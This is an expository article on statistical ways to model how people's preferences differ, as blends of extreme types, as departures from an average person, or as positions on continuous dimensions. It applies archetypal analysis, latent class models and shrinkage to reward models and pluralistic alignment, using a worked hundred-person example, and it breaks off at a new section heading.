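# Modeling human preferences as mixtures of extreme types or as deviations from a typical person

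## Three ways to describe how people differ

A preference model is a mathematical description of what people want. Researchers fit it to people's past choices and use it to predict future ones. Streaming services use such models to recommend films, and AI companies use them to train chatbots to give answers that people like.

There are three ways to model how people's preferences differ. The first treats each person as a blend of a few extreme types, such as two parts sceptic to one part enthusiast. The second starts from a typical person and records how far each individual departs from that. The third places everyone on a few continuous dimensions, as a map places towns by latitude and longitude. With plentiful data the choice may matter little, because all three can reproduce the same preferences. It matters a good deal when each person has answered only a few questions, when a group is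 small, or when many people's preferences have to be combined into one decision.

### Preference data and reward models

Data on how people differ comes in a few forms. In a pairwise choice, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In a rating, the person scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Surveys ask people directly about their values, opinions and background. Chatbot developers mostly train on pairwise choices, and Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that they often keep ratings as side information. Some developers ask people how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but before training they reduce the reply to which answer won. The winning answer was only judged better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

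PRISM, a public dataset, combines these sources. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, stated their preferences in general terms, described their backgrounds, and judged chatbot answers in 8,011 conversations (Li, Zhou and colleagues, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, 2024).

We can picture all such data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, where each cell holds the value that person puts on that item. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this table, which is hard to use because almost every cell is empty. If the items are films, the number of columns is at least manageable. For a chatbot, an item is a question together with a possible answer, and the number of possible texts is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the text's length. Current vocabularies have 32,000 word fragments or more and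 texts can run to thousands of fragments, so nobody could list all the columns. The only way to fill an empty cell is to estimate its value from other cells, including other people's, and each of the three descriptions is a rule for doing this.

In AI training the tool that fills the cells is a reward model: a model trained on human judgments that gives a score to an AI system's answer. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. To connect the scores with people's choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

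P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Training means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula has no term for the person choosing, which Li and colleagues call the assumption of preference uniformity. They prove that for any pair of answers in the training data, the best-fitting scores reproduce the share of judgments that went each way. Fitting a pooled model, meaning a single model for everyone's data that treats all people as having the same preferences, therefore amounts to counting votes.

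### A hundred people on two scales

An invented population of a hundred people illustrates the problem. Each person has a favourite style of answer from an AI assistant, rated from 0 to 10 for directness and for caution. Sixty of them, group P, favour (2, 2), which means indirect answers with few warnings. The thirty in group Q favour (8, 2), and the ten in group R favour (5, 8). The average across all hundred is (4.1, 2.6), a style that nobody favours.

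Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, draws much the same picture of real systems, with the pooled reward model in a sparse region between clusters of users. The picture illustrates an argument rather than measured results, so whether real preferences form separate clusters at all has to be tested with data.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model, in which people prefer whichever answer lies closer to their own favourite point. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies this model to AI systems. Suppose an answer's score for a person is minus the squared distance to that person's favourite, divided by ten to allow for some noise. If everyone chooses between answer A at (4, 2) and answer B at (6, 2), the Bradley–Terry formula gives members of P a 77% chance of choosing A and members of Q a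 77% chance of choosing B. For R the chance is 50%, because both answers are equally far from their favourite.

If we pool all hundred people, A wins 58% of the time. A hundred identical people with a slight leaning towards A would produce the same 58% and the same pooled scores for this pair. Pooling therefore hides the opposition between P and Q and the fact that R likes neither answer.

### One notation for the three descriptions

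Write θ_i for the profile of person i. In the example it is the pair of coordinates of the favourite answer. In a survey it could be the person's expected reply to every question, and in a language-model system it is often a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The three descriptions are then:

- Extreme types: θ_i = Σ_k w_ik a_k, where every w_ik ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_ik = 1
- Typical person: θ_i = μ + δ_i
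- Continuous dimensions: θ_i = Λ z_i

In the top line, a_k is the profile of extreme type k, and the blend weight w_ik is how much of type k person i contains. In the middle line, μ is the average profile and δ_i is person i's deviation from it. In the bottom line, z_i is a short list of coordinates, and Λ is a table of numbers that turns them into a full profile. Factor models, the classic tool of personality and intelligence research, have this third form, usually after subtracting the average.

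The conditions on the blend weights confine people to a region called the convex hull. If you stretch a rubber band around nails placed on a board at each person's position, the band and everything inside it are the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. In the example, the nails are at only three places, P, Q and R, so the band forms a triangle. The points in this triangle are exactly the blends of P, Q and R. Someone at (5, 4) is one third of each. Someone at (2, 8) is outside the triangle, so no allowed set of blend weights can describe them.

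With the extreme types at the corners, the three groups look like this:

| Group | People | Favourite θ | Blend weights w (P, Q, R) | Departure δ from (4.1, 2.6) | Coordinates z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | (2, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (−2.1, −0.6) | (2, 2) |
| Q | 30 | (8, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (3.9, −0.6) | (8, 2) |
| R | 10 | (5, 8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 5.4) | (5, 8) |

The last column is uninteresting because two coordinates represent only two scales, and Λ leaves them unchanged. In a survey of fifty questions, two or three coordinates would have to represent all fifty.

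Published methods do not always match their labels, so the restrictions on the weights are a better guide to a method than its name. In PAL, Chen and colleagues represent each user's favourite point as a blend of prototypes, which are shared reference profiles learned from the data. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in the top formula, but nothing pushes the prototypes to the edge of the population. Li and colleagues offer a "cluster-based" model in which a person is a weighted combination of cluster centres, but the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the formula is the same as Λ z_i.

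### Two senses of "mixture"

In a latent class model, each person belongs to exactly one hidden type, and the population is a mixture of types. In a blend model, each person is a mixture of types. Software for either model may print 0.5 and 0.5 for someone, which means in a latent class model that the person is equally likely to be either type, and in a blend model that the person is half of each. Seri, Rocci and Murphy (2024), in *Partial membership models for soft clustering of multivariate football player performance data*, explain the difference with a playmaker, who works as an attacker in one phase of the game and as a midfielder in another.

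The difference matters in practice. Suppose a woman has an even split between P and Q. If she is a blend, her favourite answer is at (5, 2), and an assistant that answers there matches it exactly. If she belongs to one of the two groups and the model gives each equal probability, her favourite is at (2, 2) or (8, 2), and an answer at (5, 2) misses by three points either way. Asking her a few more questions would resolve that uncertainty, but it would not change the split if she is a blend.

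The one-type model is the special case of the blend model in which each person has a single type. Qing (2026), in *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models*, calls a person "pure" if one weight equals 1 and the others are 0, and "mixed" otherwise. All hundred people in the example are pure, so both models describe them equally well.

Statisticians model blends of types in more than one way. In the partial membership model that Seri and colleagues favour, the weights apply to the whole profile at once, so someone who is half P and half R sits at (3.5, 5). A mixed membership model instead draws a type separately for each attribute, using the weights as probabilities. The same person might then get P's directness and R's caution and land on (2, 8), outside the rubber band. *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* (2016) cites the result that every mixed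 membership model can be rewritten as a one-type model with many more types. With three types and two scales, for example, there are nine combinations, and each can serve as a type. A good fit therefore does not by itself show which sense of "mixture" is right.

### The same people under different constraints

The three formulas are easy to convert into one another. The top formula becomes the last one if the columns of Λ are the extreme types and z_i holds person i's blend weights. It becomes the middle one if μ is the blend with everyone's average weights and δ_i is person i's profile minus μ. In the example, the average weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives μ = (4.1, 2.6).

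*A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard fitting methods are related in the same way. Each method approximates the data table as a table of weights times a table of profiles. Principal component analysis, a common way to find continuous dimensions, leaves the weights free. Archetypal analysis, the usual way to find extreme types, requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The clustering method k-means also requires each person to have a weight of 1 on one profile and 0 on the rest. The survey restates a theorem from 1994 that if archetypal analysis may use only one type, the best choice is the average person.

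In practice, the descriptions differ partly in what they assume before any answers are collected. Typical-person models commonly assume that departures follow a bell curve centred on zero. A bell curve fitted to the hundred people peaks at the empty spot at (4.1, 2.6). R's wish for caution lies three standard deviations above the average, so the curve predicts that about one person in 700 wants at least that much caution, when in fact one in ten does. A blend model doesn't need such a peak, because it can assume that weights near the corners of the triangle are more likely than weights near the middle.

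The other difference appears when a new person has answered few or no questions. A typical-person model starts from the average and moves away only as evidence comes in, which statisticians call shrinkage. Li and colleagues give unknown users a generic profile trained on everyone's choices with the names removed. In one test, they set seven annotators to prefer long summaries and three to prefer short ones, and the generic profile produced long summaries, about as long as those of a pooled model. Blend models can also start from the average. Chen and colleagues suggest the average of the known users as a first guess for a new one, which in the example is again (4.1, 2.6).

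The models' estimates diverge as a newcomer gives more answers. If nobody from R took part in training, the extreme types would be P and Q, and every blend would lie on the line between them. A newcomer from R would then keep a caution of 2 however many answers they gave. A typical-person model could eventually place the same newcomer at (5, 8), if its developers let δ_i vary on both scales. A continuous model's estimate depends on how many dimensions it keeps. A single dimension fitted to all hundred people by least squares, measuring from the average, runs almost parallel to the directness scale, where people vary most, and puts R at about (5.7, 2.8). The model therefore represents the ten people in R, who want very cautious answers, as wanting moderately direct ones.

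So a description can fit most people well and still omit information needed for a later decision. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for serving people with differing values, recommends keeping a record of who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should act on the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the way developers combine conflicting judgments determines which interpretations remain available to the system that learns from them.

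For P, Q and R, this means asking three questions. Does the fitted model still place ten people near (5, 8)? Could someone who saw only the fitted model tell that P and Q want opposite things, rather than concluding that all hundred people have a mild preference? If all hundred must share one assistant, a majority vote puts it at (2, 2) and averaging puts it at (4.1, 2.6). Can the people affected see which rule produced the result and who lost by it?

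## Describing each person as a blend of extreme types

The usual way to find extreme types in data is archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman (1994) introduced in *Archetypal Analysis*. They developed it because the US Environmental Protection Agency had funded computer models of ozone that took about a day to simulate one day of smog. Researchers could run only a few simulations, so they needed a few days that would represent all the others.

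Cutler and Breiman also applied archetypal analysis to six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army had taken to design face masks. Principal component analysis, the common way to find continuous dimensions, gave patterns that matched no possible head, including some with a negative distance between two points on the face. Archetypal analysis avoids this because every type it finds is a blend of real heads.

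### Two sets of weights

Let x_i be the recorded answers of person i. Archetypal analysis has two requirements:

- Each archetype is a blend of people: a_k = Σ_j b_kj x_j, where every b_kj ≥ 0 and Σ_j b_kj = 1.
- Each person is approximately a blend of archetypes: x_i ≈ Σ_k w_ik a_k, with the blend weights w_ik of the previous section.

The weights b_kj are new, and they keep the types within the range of what people actually answered. The best fit is the one with the smallest total squared error,

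Σ_i ‖x_i − Σ_k w_ik a_k‖²,

which adds up the squared distances between people's answers and the blends that stand in for them.

Finding both sets of weights at once is hard because they multiply each other. If we hold one set still, finding the other is a standard problem that computers solve reliably. Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate:

1. Pick some people at random as the starting archetypes.
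2. Hold the archetypes still and find the blend closest to each person.
3. Hold the blend weights still and move each archetype in turn to the blend of people that reduces the error most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Three archetypes fit the example's hundred people perfectly: P at (2, 2), Q at (8, 2) and R at (5, 8).

Now add five people whose favourite answer is at (4, 3), and suppose the random start happens to pick one person from P, one from Q and one of the five. The first two archetypes are already in the right place. The third moves like this:

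| Step | Third archetype | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Find everyone's closest blend | (4, 3) | 260 |
| Move the archetype | (4.67, 6.33) | 87 |
| Find everyone's closest blend | (4.67, 6.33) | 29 |
| Move the archetype | (4.99, 7.96) | 0.75 |

At first the ten people in R are far outside the triangle, and the closest available blend for them is the third archetype. Fifteen people depend on that archetype, and moving it to their average takes it most of the way to R. The other five are now inside the triangle and fit exactly wherever the archetype is, so almost nothing keeps it from moving closer to R in the next round. A few more rounds bring it to (5, 8).

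### Why the types end up on the edge

If the model has only one archetype, that archetype is the average person, because it has to represent everyone and the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

Cutler and Breiman prove that if there are at least two archetypes, but fewer than the convex hull has corners, there is always a best solution with every archetype on the hull's boundary. If an archetype is in the interior, we can move it directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. The archetypes then span all of the old region and more, so nobody is further from the region than before. The move therefore never makes the fit worse, and it usually makes it better.

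The argument doesn't depend on whether the population contains any types. Cutler and Breiman drew 100 samples of 1,000 points from an oval, bell-shaped cloud, cut off the outermost points, and fitted four archetypes to each sample. The archetypes gathered around the ends of the cloud's long and short axes. They correctly described the cloud's extent, but they weren't evidence that four kinds of people had produced it.

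Seth and Eugster (2014), in *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis*, describe an archetype as an unsurpassable example of a type. Among the comic-book heroes they use to illustrate this, the fastest and the strongest are archetypes, while most have a mix of abilities. A person with none of the abilities is also an archetype.

### A small group inside the triangle

The blend for the five people at (4, 3) is 58% P, 25% Q and 17% R, which reproduces their favourite answer exactly. But they all want the same thing and nobody else wants anything close to it, so they may well be a separate group, and the list of types contains only P, Q and R. The average weights across all 105 people don't reveal this group either, because they still round to 60%, 30% and 10%.

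A fourth archetype wouldn't help, because three already reduce the error to zero. Alcacer and colleagues note that surplus archetypes can end up anywhere inside the hull. Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, give a similar example with five clusters of points in three dimensions. The fifth cluster lies among the other four, and the model represents it as a combination of them.

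K-means, the most common clustering method, can find a small group in the middle of the population if we allow it enough clusters, while archetypal analysis cannot be relied on to do so however many types we use. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. On the 105 people, the best division into three clusters groups the five with P, which shifts P's centre slightly, to (2.15, 2.08), and gives a squared error of 23. With four clusters, one centre can be at (4, 3), and the error falls to zero.

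The fitted archetypal model still holds the information about the five in the individual weights. Cutler and Breiman plot each case in a triangle with the three archetypes at the corners, and in such a plot the five would form a tight clump with empty space around it. Running k-means on the blend weights would also find the clump. An analyst who reports only the types and the average weights loses this information.

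In other data, extreme types are more informative than cluster centres. Fernández, Epifanio and McMillan (2021), in *Archetypal analysis for ordinal data*, analysed the answers of 38 breast cancer patients to 28 questions about their quality of life. They compared archetypoids, which are archetypes that must be actual people in the data, with k-medoids, a relative of k-means whose centres must also be actual people. The four k-medoids centres were patients who felt good, slightly worse, worse again and bad. The four archetypoids were a patient who felt good and three who felt bad in different ways: one had mainly physical difficulties, one had pain, and one seemed to suffer psychologically. The k-medoids analysis found no real clusters in these data, but the most extreme patients still differed in informative ways.

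In Mørup and Hansen's test on film ratings from the website MovieLens, describing viewers as blends of extreme viewers lost little predictive accuracy, despite the restrictions on the weights. The larger of their two datasets had about 10 million ratings by 71,567 users. Most users had rated only a small share of the films, so the researchers measured error only on ratings that existed. They hid 10% of the ratings and predicted them. Archetypal analysis did about as well as two methods with looser restrictions and clearly better than k-means. The comparison with the looser methods is limited, though, because both got stuck in poor solutions until the researchers started them from the archetypal one.

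### Latent classes and grades of membership

Many surveys record categories rather than positions: yes or no, or one of several parties. Two older families of models deal with these directly.

In a latent class model, class k makes up a share π_k of the population and has its own probability for each answer to each question. Within a class, one answer says nothing about the next. Researchers usually fit the model by expectation-maximization, which also alternates between two steps:

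1. Given the current classes, compute each person's probability of belonging to each one. It is proportional to π_k times the probability that a member of class k would give that person's answers.
2. Divide each person among the classes according to these probabilities, and recompute the shares and the answer probabilities from the divided counts.

Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable as before, but the procedure, like archetypal analysis, can stop at a solution that is not the best.

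To illustrate the first step, suppose there are two equally large classes. Members of the first say yes to any question with probability 0.9, and members of the second with probability 0.2. Someone answers yes, yes, no. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in the first class and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 in the second, so this person belongs to the first class with probability 0.081 / 0.113, or 72%. If the person instead answers nine questions, with six yeses and three noes, the probability rises to 94%. It keeps moving towards 100% as more answers arrive in the same proportion, whereas a blend weight would not.

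Grade-of-membership models blend the types instead. The probability that person i gives answer c to question j is

Σ_k w_ik p_kjc,

where p_kjc is the probability that a pure member of type k gives that answer. This is the mixed membership model of the previous section applied to categories. Seth and Eugster trace the idea to a 1974 paper by Max Woodbury and Jonathan Clive on clinical judgment. They describe the paper as estimating patients' weights for types that the researchers had defined beforehand, whereas Cutler and Breiman describe it as deriving the types as well.

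A single question cannot separate the two models. Suppose pure members of one type say yes to any question with probability 0.9 and pure members of the other with probability 0.1. Someone who is half of each type says yes with probability 0.5, and so does someone who is equally likely to belong wholly to either type. With two questions, the blended person says yes to both with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For the person of unknown type, the probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 41%, because a first yes makes it more likely that the person belongs to the type that usually says yes.

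Seth and Eugster's probabilistic archetypal analysis joins the two traditions. For yes-or-no data, it uses the same formula as grade of membership but also requires the types to be blends of the people in the sample. Seth and Eugster used it to find types of winter tourist in a yes-or-no survey. Fernández and colleagues tried a version for unordered categories on the cancer patients and were less satisfied. It found two types of patients who felt good and two types who felt bad, and the two types in each pair differed little. But Fernández and colleagues were proposing a rival method, tested this one on only 38 people, and applied the version for unordered categories to answers that do have an order.

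### False solutions and the number of types

The alternating algorithm can stop at a solution that no small step improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Cutler and Breiman ran it from 500 random starts on each of three datasets. For the soldiers' heads, no runs ended in an inferior solution with two archetypes, but 27% did with three, 51% with four and 73% with five. For their smallest dataset, 40 temperature profiles from a fusion reactor, 76% did with five archetypes. The remedy is to run the algorithm many times and keep the best result. On these datasets, the best solution always appeared within the first five runs.

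Better starting points also help, up to a point. Mørup and Hansen proposed picking each starting archetype as far as possible from the ones already chosen, so that the search begins at the edge of the data. The documentation of yaap, a package for archetypal analysis, compares this method with random starts on a dataset of iris flowers. Five runs from spread-out points all ended with an error of 26.2, while five from random points ended with 24.9 or 25.0. The spread-out runs agreed with one another even though slightly lower errors were possible, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that they have found the best solution unless their starting points really differ.

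Choosing the number of types is harder, and Alcacer and colleagues write that no universally accepted method exists. Adding types almost always reduces the error, so analysts usually plot the error against the number of types and look for an elbow, the point after which more types reduce it only slightly. Often there is no clear elbow, as Fernández and colleagues found for the cancer patients. In a survey of student satisfaction, they found an elbow at two types, satisfied and dissatisfied, but this was so uninformative that they also reported results for three, four and five types.

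Another approach is to keep adding types as long as repeated runs give people similar weights. Alcacer and colleagues did this with the voting records of members of the US Congress on 16 bills. The fit improved steadily up to four types, with no obvious place to stop, and the results were reproducible over that range. Two types were enough to separate Democrats from Republicans. But reproducible types can still be the extremes of a continuous distribution, as in Cutler and Breiman's simulation.

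The number of types affects interpretation because fitting four types instead of three may shift the original three, so a person who was 60% "sceptic" may get a different mix without having changed an answer. If there are too many types for the number of scales, a person's weights are undetermined even within a single solution. For example, if four types sit at the corners of a square, a person in the centre can be described equally well as half bottom-left and half top-right, or as half top-left and half bottom-right. Surveys with dozens of questions and a handful of types rarely have this problem, but a model with two or three scales can.

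### Stray respondents

Because archetypes are on the boundary, they depend on the few people there. Suppose one more person joins the original hundred, with a favourite answer at (10, 10), perhaps because they misread the scale. P and Q are still two of the best three archetypes, but the third moves from (5, 8) to about (6.3, 8.5). No blend now exactly matches the ten people the third archetype used to represent. The population average moves by less than 0.1 on either scale.

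Eugster and Leisch (2010), in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis*, warn that one outlier can break down the whole solution. Their robust version gives less weight to people who are far from their closest blend, and repeats the fit with the new weights until the result settles. The yaap documentation demonstrates a method of this kind by adding five artificial outliers to the iris data. The ordinary fit moved one archetype towards the outliers, while the robust fit stayed close to the triangle of archetypes found without them.

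With preference data, this remedy can discount people who belong to a minority that the current types don't cover, because the procedure can't distinguish them from people who are far from every blend because they misread the question. Anyone who uses it should look at the people it has discounted.

Archetypoids are real respondents, so they rule out types that correspond to nobody. They are sometimes presented as a safer choice because a real person is easier to understand than a computed blend, but an archetypoid can still be an outlier. In Fernández and colleagues' analysis of 38 patients, the fourth archetypoid was the patient whose suffering seemed psychological, and her type didn't dominate any other patient's blend. The sample is too small to tell whether she was an oddity or the only representative of a larger group.

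The opposite problem occurs when the true extremes are missing from the sample. The yaap documentation simulates this by generating 1,000 points in a triangle and removing every point with a weight above 0.8 on any corner. The ordinary fit finds a triangle that is visibly too small. A relaxed version, which goes back to Mørup and Hansen, lets archetypes lie a little outside the data and comes closer to the true corners. It stretches types already apparent in the data, so it could not recover R from a sample containing only P and Q.

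### Survey scales and answering habits

Most data on attitudes come from scales such as "very low" to "very high", which researchers code from 1 to 5. Calculating distances from these codes assumes that all the steps are equal. Fernández and colleagues instead estimated the sizes of the steps from the answers of 5,609 students at a Spanish university, who had rated their satisfaction with 25 aspects of their studies. With "very low" kept at 1 and "very high" at 5, "low" and "indifferent" both came out at 1.16 and "high" at 3.16. The ordinary codes would have exaggerated the differences among dissatisfied students.

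People also differ in how they use a scale, with some ticking the ends and others staying near the middle. Some tend to agree with any statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019), which analyses attitudes to science in the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, reports that agreement is typically more common than disagreement, whichever view a statement expresses.

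Such habits especially affect archetypal analysis because they can push people to the edge of the data, where the method looks for archetypes. In a survey with 25 questions, someone who ticks 5 every time is 10 units from the midpoint, and someone who ticks 4 every time is 5 units away. The first person is also at a corner of the space of possible answers, so no blend of different answers can reproduce theirs. Suppose two people agree and disagree with the same statements, but one ticks 5 and 1 while the other ticks 4 and 2. They may hold identical opinions, but the first is a candidate for an archetype, and the second looks like a weaker version of it.

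The student survey shows how hard it is to tell opinions from answering habits. Fernández and colleagues tried two, three, four and five types, and each time one type was a student who had ticked 5 on all 25 questions. With five types, another was a student who had ticked 1 on all 25. They interpret these as complete satisfaction and complete dissatisfaction. But a higher score meant more satisfaction on every question, so a delighted student and one who ticked 5 throughout to finish quickly would give identical answers. Some evidence supports their interpretation. With three types, most medical students were mainly the satisfied type and most electrical engineering students were mainly the dissatisfied one. Answering habits alone are unlikely to explain that difference, though they could still account for some of the students at the extremes.

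*Modeling Human Responses by Ordinal Archetypal Analysis* (Wedenborg, Harborg and colleagues, 2024) builds how people use the rating scale into the model. It assumes that each answer reflects a hidden position on a continuous line, which cut-points divide into "1", "2" and so on. The model estimates the cut-points and the archetypes together. In a second version, each person has their own cut-points, so one person can tick 5 and another 4 when they hold the same hidden opinion.

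The researchers first tested both versions on 1,000 simulated respondents with 20 answers each. When the respondents used the scale in different ways, the version with personal cut-points was best at recovering their true blends. But it also fitted noise, and it was worse than the simpler methods at restoring the original answers after the researchers corrupted some of them. Giving each respondent 100 questions reduced the problem but did not remove it when respondents used the scale differently.

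Wedenborg and colleagues then analyzed answers from 1,897 respondents in Great Britain to 21 questions about basic values in the 2016 European Social Survey. The questions are a short form of the Portrait Value Questionnaire, according to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which studies a later round of the survey. The error again gave no clear number of types, so they chose the largest number that repeated runs reproduced well, which was four. One type looked conservative, another looked rebellious, a third identified strongly with the questions in general, and the fourth did not.

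Habits of agreeing and disagreeing would produce these last two types. The questions cover values that tend to conflict, such as respect for tradition and a taste for adventure, so someone who identifies with nearly all of them may just tend to agree. However, similar types appeared in all four methods compared, including the one with personal cut-points, which should have corrected for at least part of such a habit. This evidence is weaker because that method is prone to overfitting, with only 21 answers from which to learn how each person uses the scale. Wedenborg and colleagues don't settle whether the two types reflect people's values or their answering habits.

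Analysts can check the answers for habits such as a tendency to agree. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026) does this in a latent class analysis of a survey with 12 questions about the causes of failed computer-network projects. One class, with 201 members, blamed almost everything. Only 12 of them gave the same answer to every question, and all 12 chose "slightly agree" rather than the end of the scale. Two other classes had almost the same overall level of agreement but blamed different things, which a mere tendency to agree would not explain. The paper treats this as the balance of evidence rather than proof.

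A blunter remedy is to subtract each person's average answer before fitting. This removes a general tendency to agree, but in the student survey it would also have removed the difference between students who liked everything and students who liked nothing. Researchers can avoid that loss by wording some questions so that a satisfied student would disagree with them, but they have to do this before collecting the data.

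## Describing each person as a departure from a typical one

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet proposed in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* (1835) that the study of society should start from the "average man", whom he compared to the centre of gravity of a body. He wrote that if we knew this man's measurements completely, we could regard him as "the type of perfection", and departures from his proportions would be deformity or disease.

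The idea came from astronomy, where repeated measurements of a star scatter around its true position and their average is a good estimate of it. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, describes how Quetelet applied this to people. He took the average to reflect a constant cause and attributed individual differences to accidental causes that cancel out in large numbers. At first he called the average man a fiction, but later he treated him as a real type. Some data seemed to support this view. Francis Galton, in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), reports that measurements of 5,738 soldiers deviated from their average almost exactly as the theory predicted. The bell curve describes how the soldiers vary, but it gives no reason to think of that variation as error, because soldiers don't share one true size the way measurements of a star share one true position.

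Quetelet warned that laws about masses of people are imperfect when applied to individuals. He imagined that a careful man might keep a table of his own normal measurements, which his doctor could consult when he fell ill. Most patients have no such table, so the doctor has to compare them with the average man. Modern typical-person models combine the average with the person's own record, and rely more on that record as it gets longer.

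### Nobody was average on ten measurements

In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements that matter for clothing, and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. Between a quarter and a third of the men usually qualified on each measurement. Daniels then applied the ten tests in turn, keeping only the men who passed each one. 1,055 men passed on height, 302 of them also passed on chest circumference, and 143 of those also passed on sleeve length. The next six tests left 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2 men, and nobody passed all ten.

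Multiplying the pass rates for the separate tests explains much of this result. If the ten measurements were unrelated, only about one man in 350,000 would pass every test. Body measurements are correlated, which is why 28 men passed the first five tests rather than the six or so expected if they were unrelated, but no man passed all ten. A survey with ten questions has the same problem, because many people can be near the average on each question while hardly anyone is near it on all of them.

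So designing for the average profile μ alone is a mistake. Daniels recommended designing for a range. For example, a doorway built for men up to 6 feet 1 inch tall lets 95% of men through without stooping. His result is consistent with the formula θ_i = μ + δ_i, which gives each man his own departure from the average on every measurement. Those departures are hard to estimate when there is little data about each person.

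### How far to trust a few answers

Statisticians call this a hierarchical or random-effects model. On the upper level, people's departures δ_i follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². On the lower level, each answer a person gives equals their true position θ_i plus noise with variance σ². The noise arises because people misread questions, change their minds and react to details of the wording.

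Suppose person i has given n answers with an average of y_i. We could use y_i as the estimate, or ignore it and use μ. A compromise is

estimate = μ + B(y_i − μ),

where B is a number between 0 and 1. The average squared error of this estimate across the population is

(1 − B)²τ² + B²σ²/n.

The left-hand term is the cost of ignoring real differences between people, and it grows as B falls. The right-hand term is the cost of believing noise, and it grows as B rises. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the best balance:

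B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

This is called shrinkage, and its strength depends on how much people differ, how noisy their answers are and how many answers there are. The derivation uses only the variances, so the formula gives the best compromise of this form however the population is distributed. If the departures and the noise follow bell curves, no rule of any form has a lower average error.

On the caution scale of the running example, the ninety people in P and Q want a caution of 2 and the ten in R want 8, so the mean is 2.6 and the variance is 3.24. If the noise variance is 9.72, a single answer is typically about three points off, and B = n/(n + 3). For a member of R who has given three answers that average 8, B is one half and the estimate is 5.3. With 27 answers and the same average, B is 0.9 and the estimate is about 7.5.

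An analyst who doesn't know τ² in advance can estimate it from the same answers. The variation within each person's answers gives a σ² of 9.72, so averages of three answers should have a noise variance of 3.24. If these averages vary across people with a variance of 6.48, the remaining 3.24 is real disagreement between people, which is τ². With many people, three answers each are enough to measure how much people differ, even though they reveal little about any one person.

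Stigler (1990) explains shrinkage with Galton's idea of regression. Some people who give extreme answers have extreme views, while others have moderate views and happened to answer extremely. The best prediction of their true positions is therefore less extreme than their answers.

### Who pays for the lower average error

Shrinkage makes the estimates much more accurate overall, but not for everyone. The table gives the expected squared error for the example's hundred people, first with each person's own average as the estimate and then with shrinkage.

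| Answers per person | Own average, anyone | Shrunk, P and Q | Shrunk, R | Shrunk, all hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.24 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| 27 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When each person has given three answers, shrinkage halves the average error. It cuts the error by almost three quarters for the ninety people near the mean but multiplies it by two and a half for the ten in R. At this number of answers, shrinkage increases the error for anyone more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and R is three standard deviations away. The added error gets smaller in absolute terms as people give more answers, so shrinkage does the most harm to unusual people who have given few answers.

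In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved a theorem that makes it hard to dismiss shrinkage on these grounds. When we estimate at least three quantities from noisy measurements, a shrinkage rule has a lower expected total squared error than the separate measurements, whatever the true values are. Efron gives the simplest form of the rule in a short review. If each measurement has a noise variance of 1, we multiply all n measurements by 1 − (n − 2)/S, where S is the sum of their squares. For measurements of 1, 2 and 2, S is 9 and the multiplier is 8/9. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* describes the theorem as a rude shock to statisticians, who had assumed that the separate measurements were obviously the correct estimates.

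The theorem applies to the total error, though, and the error for any one quantity can rise. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied the method to baseball players' batting averages early in a season. They included Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats, because they wanted an extreme performer in the sample.

In another paper, Efron and Morris proposed limiting how far shrinkage may move any single estimate, and found that this gives up only a small part of the total gain. The same is true in the running example. Suppose each person has given three answers, and we shrink halfway to the mean but never move anyone by more than 0.9 points. The expected error for R falls from 8.10 to about 4.0, while the average for all hundred people rises only from 1.62 to about 1.8. A member of R whose answers average 8 now gets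 an estimate of 7.1. Developers can therefore protect unusual users with little loss of average accuracy, but they have to add the limit deliberately, because a method that minimises average error won't impose one by itself.

### Choice models with varying coefficients

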